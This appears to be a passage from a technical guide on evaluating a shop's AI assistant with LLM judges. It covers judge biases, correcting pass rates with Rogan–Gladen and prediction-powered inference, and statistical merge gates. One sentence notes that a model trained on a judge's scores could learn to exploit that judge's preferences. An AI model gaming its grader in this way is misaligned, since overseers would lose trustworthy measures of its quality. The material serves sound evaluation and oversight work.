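Older research found that LLM judges preferred longer answers and often favoured an answer because of its position in a pair, but current models behave differently. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked judges to choose between two answers, then changed something that shouldn't affect the choice. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question unchanged.

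Swapping the order changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five LLM judges from 2026. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight were biased by position, and swapping the order changed up to 24 verdicts in 100. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one set of questions, which again shows that a judge can be consistent and still biased.

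GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 judges tended to turn against the better answer when the researchers padded it. Adding emotional wording or invented citations to the better answer also swayed current judges. Some of these changed verdicts may not be errors, because distrusting an invented citation may be sensible and a change of tone may make an answer less clear.

The shop's pass-or-fail rubric applies to one reply at a time, which rules out position bias. If the team asks a judge to choose between the baseline's reply and the candidate's, it should show the pair in both orders and record a tie if the judge's choice changes. To test for length bias, the team can add two harmless sentences to some good replies and see whether the judge still passes them.

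Models still prefer their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote each one. Each model placed its own answer higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Neither giving the judges a rubric nor revealing the models' names removed the preference. Every judge ranked the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain the gap, although the other judges' average isn't a medical gold standard.

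Judges also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open models, and no model judged its own answers. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family an advantage of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Before this comparison, the Qwen judge seemed to favour Qwen answers by 16 points and the Yi judge seemed to have no such bias, largely because Qwen wrote better answers.

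Strict criteria reduce a model's bias towards its own outputs but don't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias using tests that code could verify. GPT-5 made few errors overall, but it wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, where criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Asking about each criterion in a separate call slightly increased the bias, though separate calls otherwise make rubrics more reliable.

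This matters most when the shop considers switching its assistant to a different model. If the judge is from the same model family as the candidate but not the baseline, its mistakes may make the change look better than it is. A model trained on the judge's scores could also learn to exploit the judge's preferences. The shop can use a judge from a third family, and it should label replies from both versions. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of the baseline's bad replies and 25% of the candidate's, a single specificity figure for both versions wouldn't show the difference.

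## Estimating the true pass rate from an imperfect grader

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the pass rate that people would have given. This correction is much more reliable for a single version of the assistant than for comparing two versions, because the judge may make different mistakes on each.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good replies and wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

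p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (1 − q₀) + Jθ

where J is Youden's J, or q₁ + q₀ − 1. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. If it passes 85% of replies, the estimated true rate is (0.85 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 91.7%. The raw score is too low because most replies are good. Of 1,000 replies, 917 are good and the judge wrongly fails 92 of them, while it wrongly passes only 25 of the 83 bad ones. With this judge, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 75%. Below that, the raw score is too high, so an assistant with a true rate of 50% would score 60%.

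The formula can give impossible estimates. If the judge passed 93% of replies, the estimate would be 105%, which Lee and colleagues would cut to 100%. The team should treat such a result as a warning because, although it may be due to chance, the judge may also be more lenient on the test cases than it was on the calibration set.

### The margin of error

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

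Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of test cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. The first term is the usual uncertainty from sampling the test cases. The second and third come from estimating specificity and sensitivity on a limited number of labelled replies. Dividing by J² makes all three terms larger, and they become very large when the judge is close to guessing.

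Suppose the shop has 400 test cases and a calibration set of 200 random replies, about 17 of them bad. The raw pass rate of 85% has a margin of error of 3.5 points. Dividing by J would raise the margin to 5.8 points even if the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, and uncertainty about those rates raises it to 9.3. Half of the variance comes from sensitivity, even though the shop measured it on 183 good replies, because an error in sensitivity affects the verdicts on all the good replies. Specificity, measured on the 17 or so bad replies, contributes about a tenth.

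The human labels on those 200 replies already give an estimate of the pass rate. If the labellers passed 183 of them, the estimate is 91.5% with a margin of 3.9 points. The corrected estimate from the judge would still have a margin of 7.3 points even if the judge graded an unlimited number of cases, so the shop would do better to ignore the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when correction beats plain human labelling, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity. At a true pass rate of 50%, sensitivity and specificity must each be at least 85% for correction to be better. The same formula gives a minimum of about 94% at the shop's rate of 91.4%. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the requirement on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

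### Why failures are the scarce labels

At a true pass rate of 91.4%, 100 random conversations contain only about nine failures, too few to measure the judge's specificity. The shop would need to label about 580 conversations to find 50 failures.

This matters little for the overall pass rate, where specificity has a small weight, but more for account takeovers, where 30% of conversations fail, and for checking whether the judge treats two versions alike.

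Lee and colleagues propose choosing the mix of good and bad replies in the calibration set to make the interval shorter. The team first labels a small pilot set, such as ten replies of each kind, and estimates the judge's two error rates. It then aims for

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m₁

where κ is the judge's error rate on bad replies divided by its error rate on good ones. For the shop, κ is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so a budget of 200 labels would cover about 47 bad replies and 153 good ones.

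In simulations, this allocation gave shorter intervals than an equal split. For the shop, it gives a margin of 9.5 points, compared with 10.8 for 100 of each. But a random sample gives a slightly smaller margin, 9.3 points, because the rule assumes both error rates are close to zero, and this judge wrongly passes 30% of bad replies.

The rule also doesn't account for the labels needed to find the failures. Someone has to label a reply to know whether it is bad, so collecting 47 bad replies by random sampling would take about 550 labels. Sampling that targets likely failures needs fewer labels, but it may find mostly obvious failures and make the judge's specificity look too high.

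*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) raises further problems with basing the allocation on a pilot. The pilot uses part of the budget, the team has to organise a second round of labelling, and pooling the labels from both rounds can bias the estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) instead divides cases into groups and assigns fewer human labels to those where the judge predicts people's ratings well. This reduced the number of labels by up to 12.9%, but only when the judge was very good in one group and poor in another.

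### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the replies that the team wants to evaluate. The team compares the judge's pass rate with people's on this sample, then adjusts the judge's pass rate on the other replies by the difference:

θ = p_test − (p_cal − h_cal)

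Here p_test is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies, p_cal is its pass rate on the labelled ones, and h_cal is people's pass rate on those same labelled replies. Suppose people pass 91.5% of the labelled replies and the judge passes 85%. The judge is 6.5 points too strict, so if it passes 84% of the unlabelled replies, the estimate is 90.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

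θ = h_cal + λ(p_test − p_cal)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The software sets λ to the value that minimizes the variance. For the shop's judge, that value is about 0.36, and the estimate becomes 91.1%.

The table compares the methods for the shop's judge, with 200 random labels, a true pass rate of 91.7% and enough judge verdicts to make their sampling error negligible.

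| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.3 points |
| PPI | ±4.6 points |
| Human labels only | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is better than guessing but imperfect and the labelled replies are a random sample. They also tested the methods on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of each set (41 to 49 votes) for calibration. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

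Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the judge is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of labelled replies, N is the total number of replies, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the shop's judge, ρ² is about 0.22. With 200 labels among 10,000 replies, the judge adds the equivalent of about 54 labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each label counts as about 1.5 labels, and says a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using. The guidance also calls for at least 30 labels per version that the team hasn't used to tune the judge.

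### When the labelled replies differ from the test cases

PPI assumes that the average gap between the judge's scores and people's scores is the same in the labelled and unlabelled replies. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, but allows the share of good replies to differ.

Suppose the shop deliberately builds a calibration set in which half the replies are bad. The judge passes 60% of this set and people pass 50%, so the judge looks 10 points too lenient. PPI would adjust an observed 85% to 75%, although the true rate is 91.7%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 91.7%, because it measures the judge's errors on good and bad replies separately. The shop could correct the PPI estimate by weighting the labelled replies if it had recorded each one's probability of being selected.

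Rogan–Gladen fails if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration replies and the test cases. For example, the calibration set might contain mostly short replies, on which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.9. The same observed pass rate of 85% would then be corrected to 84.6% instead of 91.7%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can affect a judge's error rates. They suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long replies, but this leaves fewer labels in each group.

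With Rogan–Gladen, a team can reuse the judge's error rates without labelling every new version's replies, whereas PPI requires fresh labels for each version. Reusing the rates is safe only if they are the same for every version.

### Comparing the baseline with a candidate

If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, the observed difference between them is J times the true difference. Suppose a candidate lowers the shop's true pass rate by 5 points, from 91.4% to 86.4%. The observed rate falls by only 3 points, from 84.8% to 81.8%. Dividing the observed difference by J recovers the true difference but also magnifies the noise.

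Now suppose the candidate writes in a more confident style, which makes its bad replies harder to spot and lowers the judge's specificity to 0.5. The observed rates are then 84.8% for the baseline and 84.6% for the candidate, so the drop almost disappears. Correcting the candidate's score with the baseline's error rates gives 90.9%, which still misses nine-tenths of the drop. If specificity fell to 0.4, the corrected score would be 93.2%, and the worse version would look like an improvement.

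Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that comes from sharing calibration in this way:

bias = (θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀) / J

Here θ is the candidate's true pass rate, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the changes in the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the baseline to the candidate, and J is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the baseline. The fall in specificity from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 4.5 points to the candidate's corrected score. A rise in sensitivity of 0.05 would add 7.2 points. When most replies are good, as they are here, a small change in how the judge treats them can distort a comparison more than a large change in how it treats bad ones.

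Judges often treat versions differently. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared 20 pairs of coding agents on 250 software issues, using test results as the reference. Three judges scored every pair, and 32 of the 60 judge-pair combinations showed a detectable error specific to one version. The judges were also more likely to pass failed solutions from more capable agents. On a customer-service benchmark, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two assistants because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored.

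Reusing the older version's calibration raised the average error in the coding comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase is noise, since dividing by an uncertain J magnifies chance errors even when the judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide error rates that differ between the systems being compared. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested how often six models made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. An automatic scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses. But the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. On 300 matched cases, the difference between two of the prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer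 and 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may be wrong too.

Grader errors specific to one version can also hide an improvement. In an example that Arawjo built from synthetic data, a developer tells an assistant to write more plainly, but a judge biased towards long answers shows no difference. With 15 human-labelled items per version, PPI estimates a gain of 1.43 points out of 25, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge had looked reliable, with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1.

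### Fiedler's simulations and a reversed result

Fiedler simulated two models with a true difference of 5 points and varied the quality of the judge. When J was only 0.05 lower for one model than for the other, Rogan–Gladen intervals based on shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely, even with moderately good judges. In other simulations, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.6 for the second. At the largest gap, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to the nominal 95% coverage.

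The study then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key showed whether the judges were right. For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as the version in use and applied its calibration to Gemma.

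The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared calibration | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval −49.3 to −19.4). With the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimated difference was −21.8 points. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity between the two models' answers. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so applying Qwen's calibration to Gemma counted many correct answers as wrong.

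Separate calibration removed the false certainty, but its interval of −63.5 to +52.8 was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly excluded the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so an unlucky choice of labelled questions may explain much of the error.

The difference between two models' raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, as the judge, overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the raw difference was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6. A team that checked only the difference would have missed how inaccurate the judge's scores were.

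Fiedler recommends reporting J for each version and the difference between versions, ΔJ, with confidence intervals for both. In biology, these measures clearly showed a problem. With Mistral Large, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ excluded zero. In maths, J was 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two nearly equal models. These measures can therefore give a good reason not to share calibration, but they can't show that sharing is safe.

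The shop would also need many labels to estimate ΔJ well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.7 to 0.5, it would need about 90 failures from each version. Finding them by random sampling would take about 1,050 labels for the baseline and 660 for the candidate. With that many labels, the shop could compare the versions without the judge, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and would probably detect the 5-point drop.

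### When to label more or repair the grader

Correcting a score can make a comparison worse if there are too few labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their Chatbot Arena results, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. With 10% of the data for calibration, the raw scores gave exactly the right order in 86% of 100 random splits, compared with 46% for the corrected scores. With 40% for calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

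If the judge is reasonably good but the interval is too wide to settle the question, the shop should label more replies. To compare two versions, it should choose cases at random and have people label both versions' replies to each one. This measures the judge's errors on those versions, so the comparison doesn't depend on old calibration. The shop can then apply PPI++ to the difference between the versions on each case.

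The judge may not save much labelling when two versions are being compared, because they usually succeed and fail on many of the same cases. This leaves fewer differences for the judge to help measure. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels narrowed the interval by only 5%.

Repairing the judge is the better choice when its mistakes follow a pattern with a fixable cause, such as a vague criterion or a question that code could answer instead. After a repair, the shop has to measure the judge's errors again on new labels and regrade both versions.

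When neither is possible in time, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result. If J is 0.1, for example, the shop could report the pass rate among human-labelled replies, with its margin of error, and leave out the judge's score.

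## Deciding whether a change may merge

A developer at the shop rewrites two sentences of the assistant's prompt and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. The merge gate runs the suite on the new version and uses the scores to decide whether the change may merge, ideally within minutes. This decision would be difficult even with a perfect grader, because an unchanged assistant rarely gets the same score twice.

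### Three definitions of a regression

In the narrowest sense, a regression is a single case that the baseline passes and the candidate fails. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip. They studied five updates to small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but they also caused negative flips. On one set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

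A regression can also mean a fall in the pass rate for one intent or in the weighted total for all traffic. The same change can be a regression under one definition but not the other. Suppose a candidate changes the shop's true pass rates as follows.

| Intent | Share of traffic | Baseline | Candidate | Good conversations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 96% | 98% | +1,000 |
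| Refunds | 30% | 88% | 90% | +600 |
| Cancellations | 15% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Account takeovers | 5% | 70% | 50% | −1,000 |
| All traffic | 100% | 91.4% | 92.0% | +600 |

The total improves, but 1,000 more victims of account takeovers get poor help each month. At the costs used earlier, $500 for a failed takeover case and $40 for a failed refund, the extra takeover failures cost $500,000 and the better refunds save $24,000. The candidate loses money unless each improved parcel answer is worth at least $476.

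*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that repairs software. The study divided 500 test cases into 52 to 60 small groups, called slices, and examined four changes to the model or prompt. Three of the changes raised the total, one of them from 37.8% to 62.4%, but each of the three also made between 7 and 13 slices worse.

Some of those losses are probably due to chance. A slice had about nine cases on average, and a single extra failure counted as a regression. The researchers also built the slices so that the baseline passed or failed nearly all the cases in each one, and a slice with a perfect score can only stay the same or get worse.

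The shop can use individual flips to decide which transcripts to read, while setting limits on both the total and the account-takeover pass rate.

### How Dropbox Dash tests a change

Dropbox applies the same rules to prompts, search settings and models as to the rest of Dash's code. Opening a pull request starts a run of about 150 chosen queries. Automated graders score the answers and return results in under ten minutes. Each run records the exact prompt, model and version of the document search so a developer can repeat it.

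Kulkarni and colleagues describe three types of check, which have different consequences.

| Type of check | Examples | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Hard check | The answer has citations; the source is present | The change cannot go forward |
| Numeric budget | Source F1 of at least 0.85; 95% of responses within 5 seconds | Dropbox does not deploy the change |
| Rubric score | Tone, formatting, quality of the writing | Dashboards record the score, and the team watches the trend |

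Source F1 combines the share of retrieved documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves. A perfect score is 1. Leaving tone out of the blocking rules is sensible, since judges tend to agree less with people on subjective criteria.

The queries run again around the time of the merge, with quick checks of latency and cost. Kulkarni and colleagues write that this run follows the merge, but also that a failure blocks the merge, so the order is unclear.

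The change then moves to staging, a copy of the product that customers do not use. There it must pass stricter thresholds on larger and more varied datasets. For major rewrites, developers can also send hundreds of requests in parallel and compare the results with those of the last accepted version. Engineers review 5 to 10% of the regression suite by hand for each release.

After release, the same graders score a sample of live traffic. Dashboards show median scores over periods such as one, six and 24 hours. If a median falls below a threshold, the team gets an alert, and the drop can trigger a rollback to the previous version.

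Kulkarni and colleagues report that the pull-request tests now stop regressions that used to reach staging. Many came from prompt edits, where changing a single word could sharply reduce citation accuracy. But the account doesn't include how many regressions the tests caught or missed, or how many good changes they blocked.

A fixed minimum score also allows quality to decline. If the minimum source F1 is 0.85, a change that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.86 can still merge. Comparing each candidate with the last accepted version would catch that drop, but could still miss a long series of smaller drops. The shop should also compare candidates with a version from several months ago.

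### Why every case cannot be required to pass

Ordinary software tests usually have to pass every time. Suppose the shop applies this rule to 150 independent cases, each of which the assistant passes 99% of the time. The chance of a clean run is

0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The gate would block 78% of harmless changes. To let 95% of harmless changes through, the assistant would have to pass each case 99.97% of the time.

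Allowing up to four failures would let about 98% of harmless changes through. However, the gate would count failures without considering which cases failed, so a change that always broke one particular case, such as the identity check test, would also get through about 94% of the time.

The strict rule still makes sense for failures that should be impossible. If the shop's refund tool is coded to refuse every unverified customer, even one refund to such a customer shows that the code is broken.

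### Repeated trials and unstable cases

Running each case several times helps to separate bad luck from a broken case. Suppose the shop runs five trials and fails a case if at least three of them fail. A case that passes 99% of trials would fail only about once in 100,000 sets of five, and all 150 cases would pass in more than 99.8% of runs of the suite. But this rule detects broken cases much better than unreliable ones. If a change lowered one case's pass rate from 99% to 70%, the rule would fail that case only 16% of the time.

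A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k trials of a case succeed. If the assistant passes a case with probability p and the trials are independent, pass^k equals pᵏ. A case with a 99% pass rate then has a pass^5 of 95%, while one with a 90% pass rate has a pass^5 of 59%. The earlier result for Claude Opus 5, which passed all 20 trials on 47.5% of cases, is its average pass^20.

Raising an observed pass rate to the power k slightly overestimates pass^k on average. If c of n trials pass, a better estimate is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only passes:

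pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If nine of ten trials pass, the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. At a 90% pass rate, pass@5 is 99.999%. Pass@k is useful when a programmer can generate five solutions and keep the one that works, but not when a customer with a cracked kettle has only one conversation.

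Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for regression tests of AI agents, cites research showing that 2 to 16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky. The usual remedy is to quarantine such a test, so that it keeps running but can't block a merge until someone repairs it.

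With an AI assistant, the instability may itself be the fault. If the assistant passes an account-takeover case only 70% of the time, about three in ten customers in that situation may get a poor reply. Quarantining the case would exclude these failures from the merge decision.

The team can look for the source of the instability by grading the same transcript several times. If the verdict changes, the judge is unstable. If the verdict stays the same but new trials give different results, the cause may be the assistant, the simulated customer or the test environment, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out which. Only cases with a faulty test belong in quarantine, with a deadline for fixing them. When the assistant is at fault, the case should stay in the gate with a required pass rate over repeated trials.

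Reruns can defeat the gate. Suppose a change lowers the pass rate on one critical case from 99% to 50%. A single trial blocks the change half the time. If the developer may rerun the case up to three times and keep any success, the change gets through 94% of the time, because the gate now tests whether at least one of four trials succeeds (pass@4) rather than whether the case passes reliably.

Requiring every case to pass encourages people to rerun the suite until they get a clean result, because even a harmless change would need an average of 4.5 runs to get one. The shop should fix the number of trials in advance and count all of them. A rerun can replace a trial that never finished because the model provider had an outage, but the log should keep the original. Timeouts that the candidate causes, for instance by calling the same tool in an endless loop, should still count.

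### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the baseline and a candidate each make one attempt at the same 150 cases.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 129 | 9 |
| Baseline fails | 2 | 10 |

The baseline passes 138 cases and the candidate passes 131, a drop of 4.7 points. A paired test looks only at the 11 cases where the two versions differ. If the change had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new pass. The chance of at least nine new failures would then be

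[C(11, 9) + C(11, 10) + C(11, 11)] / 2¹¹ = 67/2,048 ≈ 0.033

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The p-value is one-sided because the gate checks only for a decline. A two-sided test, which also checks for an improvement, gives 0.065.

An unpaired test treats the results as if they came from two separate sets of 150 cases. It gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.09, so the same drop would not be significant at the 5% level. The standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the paired test, because it also includes the chance that one set of cases is harder than the other. Running both versions on the same cases removes that uncertainty without requiring more runs.

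The paired calculation assumes the flips are independent. If all nine new failures are versions of the question about the flooded warehouse, the shop has found one problem, and the p-value is misleadingly small.

Chance alone also produces flips. If 30 of the cases each have an 80% pass rate, comparing two runs of the baseline would produce about five new failures and five new passes. The test allows for these flips as long as they are equally likely in both directions. New failures become more likely than new passes if the suite contains only cases that the baseline passed in an earlier run, because some of those passes were lucky. The shop should run the baseline again alongside the candidate. If it runs several trials per case, it can average each version's results for each case and test the differences between those averages.

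A developer should read the nine new failures whatever the p-value. If the candidate failed all nine because it had stopped looking up the refund policy, the team does not need to collect more data. The team should also check that the grader applies the same standard to both versions, since a change in writing style can create or hide a difference in their scores.

### Acceptable losses and statistical power

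A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a candidate is as good as the baseline. With ten cases, the shop would miss most moderate regressions, so a gate that blocks only on clear evidence of harm would approve nearly everything.

A team can instead set an acceptable-loss margin and merge only if the data rule out a larger loss. Suppose three of the 150 cases newly fail and three newly pass. The observed difference is zero, and its standard error is √6/150, or 1.6 points. The one-sided 95% limit on the loss is 1.645 × 1.6, or about 2.7 points. The change could merge with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2.

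Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real drop of a given size. Let δ be the true drop and d the share of cases that flip in either direction. For a paired one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of cases needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.645√d + 0.842√(d − δ²))² / δ²

If 8% of cases newly fail and 3% newly pass, δ is 0.05 and d is 0.11, so the shop needs about 270 cases. With 150 cases, it would detect this 5-point drop only about half the time. An unpaired test would need about 485 cases for each version, assuming the pass rate falls from 91.4% to 86.4%.

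Strict margins are often impractical for rare intents. Suppose the shop allows a loss of at most one point on account takeovers, and 10% of those cases flip between pass and fail, half in each direction. The observed difference is then zero, but the shop would still need about 2,700 takeover cases to rule out a loss larger than one point. It is more practical to protect these customers with hard checks in code and a person who reads the transcripts.

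### Testing several intents at once

Testing more intents creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If the shop tests 20 intents independently at the 5% level, an unchanged assistant has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of triggering at least one alarm. With four intents, the chance is still 19%.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the four p-values are 0.008 for account takeovers, 0.03 for refunds, 0.2 for cancellations and 0.6 for order status. The takeover result counts as a regression because 0.008 is below 0.0125 (0.05/4), but the refund result does not because 0.03 is above 0.0167 (0.05/3).

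The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. With 20 intents, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0025, which requires at least nine new failures and no new passes in an intent. An intent with eight cases could therefore never trigger the first alarm. The shop might do better to test only the total and the account takeovers, each at 2.5%, and treat drops in other intents as warnings.

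False alarms also accumulate across changes. Even if the gate kept the false-alarm rate for each change at 5%, a team that submits 40 harmless changes a week would have two of them blocked on average.

### Stopping early, and what AgentAssay measured

Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly and stopping the test at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate. For a two-sided 5% test checked at five evenly spaced points, the rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

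Sequential tests set their limits with repeated checking in mind. AgentAssay uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the pass rate on a refund case is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. After each trial, it updates the score

Λ = passes × ln(0.8/0.9) + failures × ln(0.2/0.1)

Each pass lowers the score by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693, so one failure cancels about six passes. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, the test clears the candidate when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and reports a regression when it reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. The test can therefore clear a candidate after 20 straight passes or report a regression after five straight failures.

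By Wald's approximations, this sequential test takes about 54 trials on average whether the true rate is 80% or 90%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 101. The sequential test takes longer if the true rate lies between the two values, so the shop also has to set a maximum number of trials.

Bhardwaj builds a gate around this test. The software runs the candidate on each scenario until the sequential test gives a result or the trial limit is reached, then compares the results with the baseline's. A scenario fails if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. It passes if there is no significant drop and the trials gave enough statistical power to detect one. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

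The gate applies the Holm correction across scenarios and then returns one of three decisions: deploy, block or manual review. A person reviews inconclusive results and candidates whose tests used too few of the agent's tools and possible paths. Manual review is useful because weak evidence would otherwise have to count as a pass or a failure. The procedure calculates an ordinary p-value after the sequential test has determined when to stop, which can distort the error rate.

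In experiments with four models and three kinds of task, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, a saving of 78%. But every trial passed and Bhardwaj introduced no faults, so the experiments show only how quickly the method clears an agent that never fails. The 100-trial baseline is also low for comparing two versions, since Bhardwaj's own formula requires 215 trials per version to detect a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80% with 90% power.

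AgentAssay can also summarize each run as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was. A statistical test on these fingerprints detected changes in behaviour with a reported power of 86%, while the pass rate showed none. Without known faults to compare against, it isn't clear how many of these changes mattered. For example, a shorter refund reply would change the fingerprint but might suit the customer better.

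Bhardwaj reports a 100% saving when the system analyses only stored traces, but acknowledges that detecting a regression requires fresh runs of the candidate. Traces from the old version can't show how a new one behaves. Another proposal uses earlier results to give the sequential test a head start. This is risky because good results from the old version would make it easier for a worse new version to pass.

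### Choosing which cases to run

When a full run takes hours, a team may want to start with the cases most likely to reveal a problem. Muse and colleagues designed CASPER to do this in four steps:

1. Run the baseline on every case and measure how the agent works, for example how much of its effort goes into testing.
2. Group the cases into slices with similar behaviour and similar results.
3. Run the new version on one to four cases from each slice.
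4. Use the changes in results and behaviour to rank the slices, with likely regressions first.

For all four changes, CASPER found regressed slices sooner than a random order did. The improvement, on a measure of how quickly the ranking finds these slices, ranged from 8% to 49% and was usually larger when the system ran more cases per slice. These figures are somewhat high because Muse and colleagues reported the best of 12 configurations for each dataset.

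The method also needs a history of full test runs to establish what a regression looks like, and the study covered only software repair. One of the method's measures compares the files the agent edited with those in a known correct solution, which has no direct equivalent in a refund conversation. Choosing slices would save little on the shop's 150 cases, but it could help with a nightly suite of several thousand.

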